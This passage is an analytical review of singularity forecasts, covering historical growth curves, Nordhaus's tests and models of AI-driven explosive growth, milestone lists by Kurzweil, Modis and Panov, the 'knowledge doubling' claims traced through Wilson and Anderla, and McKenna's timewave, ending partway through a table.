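Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence for smooth acceleration in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found very little. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but a single jump explains that at least as well as smooth acceleration since the start of farming. Most of the earlier data are too poor to show which explanation is right. Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, for instance, seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The better archaeological series fit smooth acceleration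 slightly less well.

An error of a factor of 1.5 in one ancient population estimate is enough to create or remove the trend of accelerating population growth. Roodman starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, and Johansen and Sornette put the population at about 300 million in the year 0 and 600 million about 1,600 years later. On these figures, the population doubled about every 1,600 years both before and after the year 0, so growth did not accelerate. If only 200 million people were alive in the year 0, the doubling time fell from about 1,800 years before that date to about 1,000 years after it.

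One commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepted that these early figures are useless for this purpose, but thought that without them the answer depends mostly on what was plausible beforehand. A series of three exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a smooth curve, so a good fit means less. It also fits badly after 1500, when the data are best. Another commenter was only mildly impressed by the argument from simplicity, and could think of concrete causes for sudden shifts but only vague ones for smooth acceleration. The first commenter replied that only the start of farming gives an obvious reason for a jump, and that the industrial revolution has so many explanations that together they begin to look like continuous change.

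Garfinkel's argument is a strong objection to any date predicted by extending a curve through prehistory, but it is weaker evidence that growth will stay at its present rate. As Holden Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth*, if a new kind of growth began with industry, another might begin later.

### The record since 1960

The accelerating curves fit worst in the most recent decades, which have the best data. According to a passage in *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy was growing by about 6 percent a year in 1965, but by only about 3.5 percent after it had doubled three times. Three doublings make an economy eight times as large, and on Roodman's line it should then grow about 3.2 times as fast.

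*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) fitted a curve to the World Bank's growth rates and found them settling toward 2.5 percent a year, with 2.7 percent in 2014. Growth at a steady rate is exponential and gives no date for a singularity. By contrast, Roodman's line implies growth of about 8.5 percent for 2026.

Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can yet tell whether this one is permanent. But even the recent figures partly reflect China and other poorer countries catching up with richer ones, and that source of growth will eventually run out.

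### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs that would appear before explosive growth. He built a model in which rapid improvement in computing spreads through the economy. Whether growth explodes depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

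Suppose that information and conventional inputs start out equally important, and that information then becomes 1,000 times more plentiful while the other inputs stay the same. If each input earns what it adds to production, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output rises | Share of income going to information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.1% |
| 1 | 32 times | 50% |
| 2 | 266 times | 97% |

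If information substitutes poorly for other inputs, even an infinite amount of it would only double output, because the scarce inputs limit production. If it substitutes well, it drives growth and also receives nearly all the income, so income shares can show which case applies.

*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of Nordhaus's paper, counts six tests. One is that productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing. Another is that the share of income going to the owners of capital should approach 100 percent. Nordhaus concluded from the tests together that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100.

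These tests might give little warning of explosive growth. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. When it made up a thousandth of the total, it would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, too little to notice in national statistics. About 7 to 13 years later, it would make up a tenth of the total and add about 5 points, and a year or two after that about 10. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that no explosion was under way in 2015, but weaker evidence about the 2030s and 2040s.

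### What AI would have to replace

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) of more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, the economy doubles in about 2.6 years. Davidson argues that AI able to do people's work could cause such growth by restoring a feedback loop that falling birth rates broke, in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further.

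Johansen and Sornette had worked out when such a loop leads to a singularity with a constant population. They let technology A and capital K grow together, with

dA/dt = bA^θK^β

Here θ measures how much existing technology helps researchers improve it, and β measures how much additional capital helps them. Output reaches infinity in finite time if θ + β is greater than 1. This does not happen if both are 0.4, but it would if machines that do research raised β to 0.7.

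The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in assumptions can overturn results of this kind. Once AI replaces all labour, output depends only on inputs that investment can increase. If output is proportional to Kᵅ, where K is the stock of these inputs, it goes to infinity when α is above 1, but diminishing returns eventually slow growth when α is even slightly below 1.

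That is a good reason to reject the infinity, but growth could take a long time to slow. Suppose capital starts out growing by 30 percent a year and people keep investing the same share of output. With α at 0.9, capital's growth rate takes 33 years to halve, and by then capital has grown about 1,000-fold. If production still needs human workers and α is 0.4, the rate halves in less than six years, after capital has only about tripled. Explosive growth could therefore last for decades without a singularity, but only if AI replaced nearly all labour and no other scarce input, such as land or energy, became the bottleneck.

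Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a new version of the technical paper, still puts the median date of an explosion at 2047. Roodman contrasts this with the conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up. The historical data come from a world in which higher output led to more people. They don't show when machines will be able to do people's work, so even if AI restarts the acceleration, the data give no reason to expect that around 2047.

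## Lists of turning points in the history of life and technology

Researchers can estimate population in people and economic output in dollars, but technological change has no such unit, so several writers have tried to measure it by counting events. They compile a milestone series, a dated list of turning points that usually runs from the origin of life to the computer, and show that the gaps between events get shorter.

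In the usual plot, the horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both numbers range from billions of years to a few decades, so both axes are logarithmic, which means that equal steps along an axis multiply the number by equal factors.

If the points fall on a straight line at 45 degrees, each gap is the same fraction of the time between the event and the present. With a fraction of one-half, an event 4 billion years ago is followed by one 2 billion years ago, then 1 billion, and eventually by events 8, 4 and 2 years ago. The series therefore ends exactly in the present.

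### Kurzweil's countdown chart

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil drew this plot under the title "Countdown to Singularity" to support his law of accelerating returns. The points lie close to a straight line. The first gap between events is the two billion years from the origin of life to complex cells, and the last is the fourteen years from the personal computer to the World Wide Web. The events in between include the Cambrian explosion (the rapid appearance of many kinds of animals), agriculture and printing.

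Kurzweil argued that the line did not depend on his choice of events. He plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, whose "cosmic calendar" compresses the history of the universe into one year. The combined lists formed a thicker band with the same slope. Kurzweil attributed the thickness to disagreements about dates and which events to include. Another version of the chart used "canonical milestones" that Theodore Modis had extracted from thirteen of the lists.

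The chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In *The Singularity*, a 2005 post for the *Washington Monthly*, the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that extending the line was invalid because a logarithmic time axis cannot continue into the future. The chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past. This is a good answer to Drum, but it means the "countdown" cannot give a date.

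### The lists of Modis and Panov

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 302 dates from thirteen lists, one of them his own. He sorted them into time buckets, longer for the more distant past, each chosen to hold one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as a milestone. The 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. Some combine many events, such as the one dated 430 million years ago, which covers the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles.

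Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, made a similar list of twenty "biospheric revolutions". Many were crises in which an old form of life or society gave way to a new one. In one, bacteria released oxygen into the air, which poisoned many organisms and left room for others that could use it. Later entries include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first cities, the fall of the western Roman Empire and the information revolution of 1950. Panov also used the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991 as a final point.

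Panov assumed that each phase was shorter than the one before by a constant factor α, so that the date of revolution number n is

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

where T is the roughly 4 billion years that life has existed and t* is the date at which the series ends. He found that α was 2.67 and t* was 2004. He first presented these calculations in November 2003.

### Korotayev's two equations

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same kind of curve to both lists. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term history with mathematical models, turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length. A gap of 50 years, for example, is a rate of 0.02 turning points per year. With y for this rate and t for the calendar year, the best fits were

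Modis's list: y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov's list: y = 1.886/(2027 − t)

The first equation gives about one turning point per century in 1829, one per thousand years in AD 29, and one per million years two million years ago. Both curves are hyperbolas, with finite-time singularities in 2029 and 2027. In Kurzweil's exponential account, the intervals between turning points halve every decade. On Korotayev's curve, they halve each time half of the time left before the singularity passes, which took about 64 years from 1900 and would take ten years from 2009.

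The curves account for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rates span about eight powers of ten, so even fairly large errors hardly lower this figure. A typical point on Modis's list is about 20 percent off the curve. The date is also less certain than the fit suggests, since Panov's own method, applied to nearly the same data, put the singularity 23 years earlier than Korotayev's did.

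Korotayev does not expect technology to speed up enormously around 2029. World population followed a similar equation, with a singularity in late 2026, until it began to diverge from that curve in the early 1970s. He concludes that the singularity in the milestone series also marks a turning point after which change slows, and that the slowing has already begun. Sergey Grinchenko, who used another series to calculate a singularity date of 1981, also interpreted the years after it as a period of deceleration.

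Calculations by Alexey Fomin, cited by Korotayev, give the comparison with population some support. Fomin found that the number of people grew about 2.8-fold between one revolution and the next, close to the factor by which the intervals shrank. If more people produce more inventions, turning points should come at a rate proportional to population, and the two should slow down together. But this could explain only the human part of the series, and the same curve also fits billions of years before people existed.

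Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, treat the milestones and population growth as different processes. In their model of the milestones, new things arise from combinations of existing ones, so each milestone increases the number of possible combinations and multiplies the rate of new milestones by a fixed factor, about 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's. For population they use only pairs of people, which makes the number of people grow hyperbolically, whereas in the milestone series the rate grows hyperbolically. They also argue that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. If the model advances in separate steps, growth is still explosive but never becomes infinite at a finite date, so they warn against using the fitted curves for long-term predictions.

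### Modis's S-curve

Modis himself thought that his list pointed to a slowdown. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so

complexity added = constant/years to the next milestone

Modis assumes that all milestones are equally important, so one that is followed by another after 50 years adds twice as much complexity as one that is followed after 100. He calculated his complexity figures as the inverse of these gaps and did not measure complexity separately, so the figures depend entirely on that assumption.

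Modis fitted two curves to these figures, using each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date. In the exponential version, each gap between milestones is 47 percent as long as the one before, which makes the curve a hyperbola in calendar time. In the logistic version, total complexity follows an S-curve, so the amount each milestone adds rises to a peak, around 1990, and then falls. The logistic curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent compared with 30 percent for the exponential, but neither fit was poor enough to rule out its curve. Modis also objected to the exponential on common-sense grounds, because it implied that people alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that could ever happen.

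Modis concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life because the S-curve is symmetrical and starts at the Big Bang. His conclusion assumes that a single law has governed complexity from the beginning. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) instead describes cosmic development as slowing for a few billion years after the Big Bang.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) gave these dates for the next five milestones:

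| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential curve | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis wrote in 2012 that no obvious candidate had yet appeared for the milestone due in 2009. Later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, he found none for the next two dates either, and still expected the next milestone around 2033. Korotayev's equation for the same list, if taken literally and started from the Internet in 1995, would give milestones in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026.

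Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, added the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. This was ten years earlier than the S-curve forecast and fourteen years later than the exponential forecast. By his measure, change had continued to speed up, since the gap before AI was 28 years and the gap before the Internet was about 45. Both forecasts missed, but the exponential did worse because it included four more milestones by 2021. This result depends on Modis's judgement of what qualifies as a milestone, and someone who also counted the smartphone and gene editing would score the two curves differently.

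Modis fitted a new S-curve to 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. He had previously placed the peak around 1990, but it now fell between the Internet and AI, much closer to AI. The next milestone was due in 2050–2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) suggests that it will be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, which together will add less complexity than AI.

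No data point lies on the falling side of this curve, so the predicted decline comes from the shape of the curve Modis chose. The last four gaps between milestones on his list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so they have not started to lengthen, and he cannot calculate how much complexity AI added until the next milestone arrives. He finds some support in population, whose yearly increase peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his complexity curve peaks. A newborn takes roughly that long to grow up and start contributing, but Modis accepts that the match doesn't prove a causal link.

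### A list without any events

The straight line may depend very little on history, as an invented list shows. Suppose a writer picks one event from about 100,000 years ago, one from 30,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on, with the dates spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. The events themselves do not matter. The table gives the dates for a writer in 2000 and for another who does the same in 1900.

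| Years before the present | Date, for a writer in 2000 | Date, for a writer in 1900 | Years to the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98,000 BCE | 98,100 BCE | 70,000 |
| 30,000 | 28,000 BCE | 28,100 BCE | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 8000 BCE | 8100 BCE | 7,000 |
| 3,000 | 1000 BCE | 1100 BCE | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1000 | 900 | 700 |
| 300 | 1700 | 1600 | 200 |
| 100 | 1900 | 1800 | 70 |
| 30 | 1970 | 1870 | |

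Each gap is 67 or 70 percent of the time before the present, so the points lie almost exactly on a straight line. If the pattern continues, the next gaps are 20 years, 7 years, 2 years and so on, which add up to 30 years. The first writer's series therefore ends in 2000 and the second writer's in 1900. Each writer concludes that all of history has been accelerating toward a singularity in the writer's own time.

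Real lists could come out this way partly because people know recent events in more detail than distant ones. They can separate the telephone from the radio, but treat thousands of years of the Stone Age as one development. Modis raised this objection to his own work in 2012, after someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He doubted that people a thousand years from now would know what either was. He accepted that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the pattern in his milestones.

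The way Modis grouped the dates has a similar effect. If the intervals lengthen by a roughly constant factor and each one yields one milestone, the milestones will be spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Sagan's calendar, by contrast, has a fixed smallest unit of one second, or about 475 years. His entries for the last 4,800 years are all roughly 400 to 500 years apart, so that part of the list shows no acceleration. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be listing what happened in each time unit.

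The lists also overlap. Modis acknowledged in 2012 that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer had sent him a list without dates, and Modis added them himself. He dated the first humans to 2.6 million years ago and the widespread use of stone tools to 1.7 million, exactly as in Sagan's list. Only Modis's own list and Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Sagan's units were too coarse to be much use for that period. The milestones of 1900, 1950 and 1995, which strongly affect the predicted date of any singularity, therefore rest largely on Modis's choices.

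### Is the singularity always near?

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, generalized the objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that such a curve seems to shoot upward wherever the observer stops drawing it. If Benjamin Franklin had plotted the countdown chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800, and a chart plotted when the first cities appeared would have shown one then. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a phantom that moves with the observer.

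Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, repeated that the line cannot be extended. He agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but argued that its consequences change along it. When the early Internet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 computers in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas growth from 10 million to 20 million changed society. This is a reasonable defence of exponential forecasts, but the date then has to come from a threshold, which the list of milestones doesn't provide.

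Kelly's argument works for an exponential curve, but a hyperbola has a fixed end date, which need not depend on when the observer lives. Refitting the hyperbola to Modis's list without the gaps after 1900 still puts the singularity near 2030, although dates from the late 1980s to the 2080s fit almost as well. On a chart drawn with 1800 as the present, the milestones would not form a straight line. The industrial revolution would be only about 25 years in the past, but the gap after it lasts 125 years, which would put it far above the line.

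This does not make the predicted date reliable, because Modis and his sources chose even the older events from the viewpoint of the late twentieth century. Franklin would have made a different list, with more events from the eighteenth century. The predicted date of the singularity changes when another writer makes a new list, as in the invented example.

The way writers choose turning points could also explain why a fitted singularity falls somewhat later than the date of the list. On Korotayev's curve for Modis's milestones, the gap between milestones in 2000 is about 14 years. If writers are reluctant to count two turning points less than 14 years apart, their lists will level off near the present, and the fitted singularity will fall a few decades after it.

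The main reply to these objections is that independent lists agree. Korotayev admits that he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, but he began to take the lists seriously when he found that the equations for the two lists were nearly identical. Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work and had no source in common. Panov relied mostly on Russian research, and Modis on English-language sources. Only one event has essentially the same name and date in both lists. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

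This rules out copying, but both men may still have chosen events in the same way. They worked at about the same time and knew more about recent centuries than about earlier ones. If each spread his events roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, both would get a hyperbola that ends near the present, whatever events they picked. The small overlap between the lists makes this more plausible, since it suggests that the curve does not depend much on the events. Korotayev can answer that two samples of a process that really is accelerating would also give the same curve, and agreement between lists made at the same time cannot show which explanation is right.

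Lists from other periods are a better test. In 1909, Henry Adams drew up a sequence of historical phases that ended in 1921, only twelve years later, although a different starting assumption moved the end to about 2025. Panov's limit of 2004 was just a year away when he presented it. Both cases fit Kelly's objection, although two is a small sample.

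## The claim that human knowledge doubles ever faster

Another popular argument for accelerating change relies on supposed measurements of knowledge itself, whereas milestone lists depend on what each writer counts as a turning point. In its best-known form, everything people knew in the year 1 counts as one unit. The total then doubles by 1500, and again by 1750, 1900, 1950, 1960, 1967 and 1973, reaching 128 units. The American novelist and essayist Robert Anton Wilson popularised this series and asked whether it led to 2012.

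### How the series reached Wilson

Writers usually credit the doublings to the economist Georges Anderla's *Information in 1985* (1973), a forecast of information needs for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. WordDisk's *Georges Anderla*, a copy of a Wikipedia entry, attributes all seven to him but carries a notice asking for more citations.

Alvin Silverstein retold the series in *Conquest of Death* (1979), a book about the prospects for human immortality. He asked readers to assume that people had accumulated "an arbitrary single unit of knowledge" by the year 1. He wrote that scientific and technological knowledge had "about doubled" by 1500, then doubled again by 1750 and again by 1900. The passage does not explain how anyone measured this. *Robert Anton Wilson's "Jumping Jesus Phenomenon"* (2016), a post on the blog Overweening Generalist, quotes the passage and identifies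 it as the probable source of Wilson's idea.

In *Right Where You Are Sitting Now*, Wilson renamed the unit the "jesus", after the philosopher born in the year 1, and defined it as the scientific facts known in that year. Such facts sound easier to count than Silverstein's "knowledge", but nobody had counted them. Wilson saw no reason to think the acceleration had stopped, so he extended the series to 256 jesuses around 1978–79 and 512 in 1982.

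Much of the series is older than Anderla's study. In *The Future of Humanity*, broadcast on the news in September 1965, Downs (1965) gave doublings in 1750, 1900, 1950 and 1960, and credited them to a body he called the National Education Administration. His version has no doubling in 1500, so by 1960 knowledge had grown 16-fold since the year 1 by his count, and 32-fold by Wilson's.

### Six pairs of intervals, six end dates

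The formula for shrinking intervals needs only two successive intervals and the date of the latest doubling. Wilson's series contains six such pairs.

| Successive intervals (years) | Ratio q | Latest doubling | Implied end of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 and 250 | 0.17 | 1750 | 1800 |
| 250 and 150 | 0.60 | 1900 | 2125 |
| 150 and 50 | 0.33 | 1950 | 1975 |
| 50 and 10 | 0.20 | 1960 | 1962 |
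| 10 and 7 | 0.70 | 1967 | 1983 |
| 7 and 6 | 0.86 | 1973 | 2009 |

The formula requires a constant q, but here q varies from 0.17 to 0.86, so the implied dates span more than three centuries. Averaging the ratio across the whole series doesn't solve the problem, because the average of about 0.40 would have made knowledge infinite in 1977. Wilson's own additions, with intervals of roughly five and a half and three and a half years, give a date of about 1988.

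The last pair of intervals puts the end of the series within three years of 2012, but that result depends on fractions of a year. If the doubling of 1967 came half a year later, the series would end in 1988. If it came half a year earlier, both intervals would be six and a half years long and the series would never end. Nobody can date a doubling of all human knowledge that precisely. The last few intervals were also hardly shrinking, so they fit ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of about six years, nearly as well as they fit growth that becomes infinite at a finite date.

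Wilson gave a newer figure in *Cosmic Trigger Volume II*, writing during the Gulf War of 1991. He reported that, according to the computer scientist Jacques Vallée, information was now doubling every 18 months. Wilson named no publication and gave no unit of measurement. At a steady 18 months per doubling, information would have grown about 25,000-fold by the end of 2012, with no singularity. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the singularity would have come in 1994. It would come in December 2012 only if each doubling took about 93 percent as long as the last, and Wilson gave no reason to expect that.

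Wilson took the year 2012 from Terence McKenna, who held that history followed a fractal wave ending then. Wilson asked whether information would by that year be doubling a million times a second, and answered, "I don't know." He was more confident that faster information flow would make events less predictable, for better or worse. He listed economic collapse, recovery and space colonisation as likely developments.

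### What Anderla counted

Anderla studied scientific and technical publishing. *Georges Anderla e a informação em 1985* (Marchesi, 1977), a four-page summary in a Brazilian information science journal, describes counts of journals, articles, reports and conferences that start in the mid-18th century. It mentions neither the year 1 nor 1500, but a summary this short could omit a passing remark, so the early doublings may still appear in Anderla's report. They cannot come from counting journals, because the first scientific journals appeared in 1665.

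The next table takes the counts from Marchesi's summary and works out the doubling time for each.

| What Anderla counted | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific journals | About 1750–1900 | 10 to 10,000 | 15 years |
| Scientific journals | 1900 to about 1970 | 10,000 to between 30,000 and 100,000 | 21–44 years |
| Scientists | About 1800–1900 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 years |
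| Scientists | 1900–1950 | 100,000 to 1 million | 15 years |
| Scientists | 1950 to about 1970 | 1 million to 2.5 million | 15 years |
| International scientific congresses | 1950–1960 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 10 years |
| International scientific congresses | 1960–1968 | 2,000 to 3,500 | 10 years |
| Scientific and technical documents | 1957–1971 | More than fourfold | 7 years |

Only the number of scientists came to double faster. Its doubling time fell once, from 30 years to 15, and then stayed there. The growth in journals slowed. Wilson's series has knowledge doubling once between 1750 and 1900, a period in which the number of journals doubled ten times.

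The last intervals in Wilson's series, seven and six years, are close to the doubling time of documents in Anderla's study. The series may accelerate so steeply because it mixes two different measures. If a writer estimates the early doublings from a loose idea of how much people knew and takes the late ones from publication figures, the intervals will shrink dramatically even if neither quantity is doubling any faster. This is a guess, since nobody who produced or repeated the series explained the method, but it accounts for both the long early intervals and the short late ones.

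Anderla did expect rapid growth. He thought the number of researchers would rise by 7 percent a year and the output of each by 4 percent, so that the world would produce four to six times as much scientific and technical information in 1985 as in 1970. At that rate, output would double every six to seven and a half years. He saw signs that growth would soon speed up, and he rejected the view that it had already begun to slow. But he forecast growth of roughly 11 percent a year for fifteen years without giving a date when growth would end.

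### Measured growth in publications

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already found in 1961 that the number of journals doubled about every fifteen years, according to infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013). He explained this by supposing that each discovery leads to new ones at a roughly constant rate. Twice as many discoveries then produce twice as many new ones a year, which makes the growth exponential.

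Price did not expect the growth to last. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he argued that the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling periods, however high the ceiling is. He thought the slowdown had begun around 1950. With doublings every fifteen years, growth should have largely stopped by about 1995.

Human knowledge did not double ever faster. Baker and Powell (2024) report that the number of published scientific articles has doubled every 10 to 15 years since 1900, and has grown by 8 to 9 percent a year since 1980, doubling every eight or nine years. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives a range of 9 to 15 years, citing Larsen and von Ins (2010) and Bornmann and Mutz (2015). Single fields can show similar growth. Tyson (2000), in *Doubling Time*, noted that half of all astrophysics papers had appeared in the previous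 fifteen years.

Publication has therefore sped up somewhat in recent decades, which modestly supports the idea of accelerating change. In Wilson's series, the doubling time fell from 150 years to six between 1900 and 1973. The doubling time for articles fell much less, from 10–15 years to eight or nine since 1980.

Even a perfect count of articles would not measure knowledge. Two teams that publish the same result add two articles but only one finding, and an article stays in the count after someone refutes it. Anderla answered critics who thought much of the literature was worthless by pointing out that libraries kept buying more journals and readers kept consulting more titles. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that people who have twice as many articles know twice as much. Anderla also thought that, in a complex society, small changes create new needs for information,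 which people meet partly by summarising and repackaging what they already have. Such work produces more documents without any new discoveries.

The OECD distinguishes the growth of knowledge from the growth of publications. It has studied the "cognitive extent" of research from 1900 to 2020, a measure of the range of ideas science covers.

### Doubling every 12 hours

Later versions of the claim became more extreme. The mailing-list post *Knowledge Doubling Time & Singularity* (BigBooster, 2002) passed on figures credited to a 1992 conference on teacher education. These repeat the doublings of 1900, 1950 and 1960, then give a doubling every five years and a predicted doubling every 73 days by 2020.

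The most widely repeated doubling time is 12 hours. Leonhard (2014), in *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours*, reposted a 2013 article from the website Industry Tap. According to the article, knowledge was doubling every 13 months on average, and IBM expected that connecting everyday devices to the internet would cut this to 12 hours. Carroll (2022), in *23 Trends for 2023*, instead attributes to Kurzweil the claim that knowledge already doubles every 12 hours, and dates the 13-month figure to 1982. Both credit the earlier part of the knowledge-doubling curve to the inventor Buckminster Fuller.

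The 12-hour figure probably comes from IBM's white paper *The toxic terabyte*, which projected that within four years "the world's information base" would be doubling every 11 hours. The paper was about digital data and the difficulty of storing it. TMCnet's *A Good Network Management Consideration* (2010) looked back at the paper "four years in", which dates the paper to 2006 and its projection to 2010. If this is the source, people who repeated the figure rounded 11 hours to 12, changed data to knowledge, and continued to repeat the forecast after 2010.

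The forecast was also wrong about data. EMC (2011) published a study by the research firm IDC which found that the world's digital information was more than doubling every two years, and projected that 1.8 zettabytes, or 1.8 trillion gigabytes, would be created and copied in 2011. Two years is about 1,600 times as long as the 11 hours in the forecast. EMC sold data storage, so it had little reason to understate the growth.

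No one in this chain measured a 12-hour doubling of knowledge, and knowledge could not keep doubling at anything like that rate for long. *Knowledge doubling*, an online forum discussion, points out that the world would soon run out of places to store it. At two doublings a day, one unit of knowledge would grow in about four and a half months to more units than there are atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰.

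## Terence McKenna's timewave and 21 December 2012

Terence McKenna (1946–2000), Wilson's source for the year 2012, was an American writer and lecturer on psychedelic drugs. In 1971 he and his brother Dennis took hallucinogenic mushrooms in the Colombian Amazon. McKenna said a voice there led him to a map of time hidden in the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination. He turned the map into a curve, the timewave, which he said charted the whole of history. The curve ends at zero on the "zero date", which he eventually set at 21 December 2012.

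### What the curve is meant to measure

McKenna called the quantity on the curve "novelty". In his 1987 article *Temporal Resonance*, he gave connectedness and complexity as synonyms. The opposite of novelty is habit, or repetition. The curve is inverted, so it falls as novelty rises, and zero is maximum novelty.

McKenna thought the universe had become steadily more connected since its beginning, from atoms to molecules, life, language and writing, and that each stage came faster than the one before. *Terence McKenna's Psychedelic Compressionism* (St John, 2023) reports that by the late 1990s McKenna was telling audiences that twenty years now produced as much novelty as a billion years had produced five billion years ago. He started from the idea of accelerating change, extended it to the whole cosmos, and added an exact sequence of rises and falls in novelty and an end point.

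McKenna never gave a way to measure how novel an event was. Von Foerster fitted his equation to population estimates, and Modis at least had a list of dated milestones. The timewave's numbers come entirely from the I Ching, and the curve is compared with history only after it is finished.

### From 64 hexagrams to a fractal

The I Ching contains 64 hexagrams, figures made of six lines that are each broken or unbroken. McKenna counted how many lines change from each hexagram to the next in their traditional order, the King Wen sequence. The first hexagram has six unbroken lines and the second has six broken ones, so the first count is 6. The next is 2. He also counted the change from the last hexagram back to the first, which makes 64 counts in all.

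None of the counts is 5, and exactly a quarter of them are odd. In *Derivation of the Timewave from the King Wen Sequence of Hexagrams*, McKenna took such features as signs of deliberate design. A computer generated more than 27,000 random sequences, and only four shared three features of the real one. This is weaker evidence of design than it looks, because McKenna had found the features in the real sequence before the comparison. Even if somebody arranged the hexagrams deliberately, it wouldn't follow that their order describes time.

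McKenna drew the 64 counts as a jagged line, turned a copy upside down and fitted the two together. He then laid out this double line at three sizes: six small copies in a row for a hexagram's six lines, two copies three times as long for its two halves, and one copy six times as long for the whole figure. The six small copies give 6 × 64 = 384 positions, each with a number.

In 1996 the British mathematician Matthew Watkins condensed the procedure into one formula, in *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?* It has this form:

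number = |a₁ + 3a₂ + 6a₃| + |b₁ + 3b₂ + 6b₃|

Each a is the difference in slope between the two lines at one of the three sizes, and each b depends on the gap between the lines. The bars mean any minus sign is dropped. At position 4, for example, only the smallest size contributes, with a₁ = −3 and b₁ = 4, so the number is 7. Positions 0, 1 and 2 get zero because the two lines meet there.

The second stage is the work of Peter Meyer, a programmer who began writing timewave software for McKenna in 1986. In Meyer (1999), *The Mathematical Definition of the Timewave*, the value of the curve x days before the end is

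y(x) = … + v(64x)/64 + v(x) + 64v(x/64) + 64²v(x/64²) + …

where v(x) is the number at position x on the list of 384, which starts again from the beginning whenever it runs out. The terms on the left add finer and finer detail, and the terms on the right add longer and longer swings. The sum stays finite because the terms on the left shrink, and those on the right eventually land on the zeros at the start of the list.

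Replacing x with 64x moves every term one place along and multiplies the total by 64:

y(64x) = 64y(x)

If the curve's value is 10 when 100 days remain before the end, it is 640 when 6,400 days remain. The curve's shape over any period also recurs over a period 64 times as long and 64 times as far from the end, which makes it a fractal, a figure that repeats its pattern at different scales. McKenna called two such periods "resonances" of each other and expected their events to be alike.

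Johansen and Sornette used population figures to estimate the end date and the ratio by which successive swings shorten. In the timewave, the ratio is 64 because there are 64 hexagrams, and the formula does not determine the end date.

### How McKenna reached the date

Since x counts days before the end date, the curve has the same shape whichever date a user chooses. Meyer (2014), in *The Zero Date Reconsidered*, stresses that the theory doesn't imply 21 December 2012 or any other end date.

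McKenna tried several dates. *Seventies Dreams and 21st Century Realities* (Whitesides and Hoopes, 2012) reports that the first was 16 November 1971, his twenty-fifth birthday. Later ones included a date tied to Comet Kohoutek, which passed the Earth in 1973. By 1975 he was counting from the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, using cycles built from the numbers 6 and 64.

| Length of cycle (days) | In years | Start, if the cycle ends on 21 December 2012 |
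|---|---|---|
| 6 | | 15 December 2012 |
| 6 × 64 = 384 | 1.05 | 3 December 2011 |
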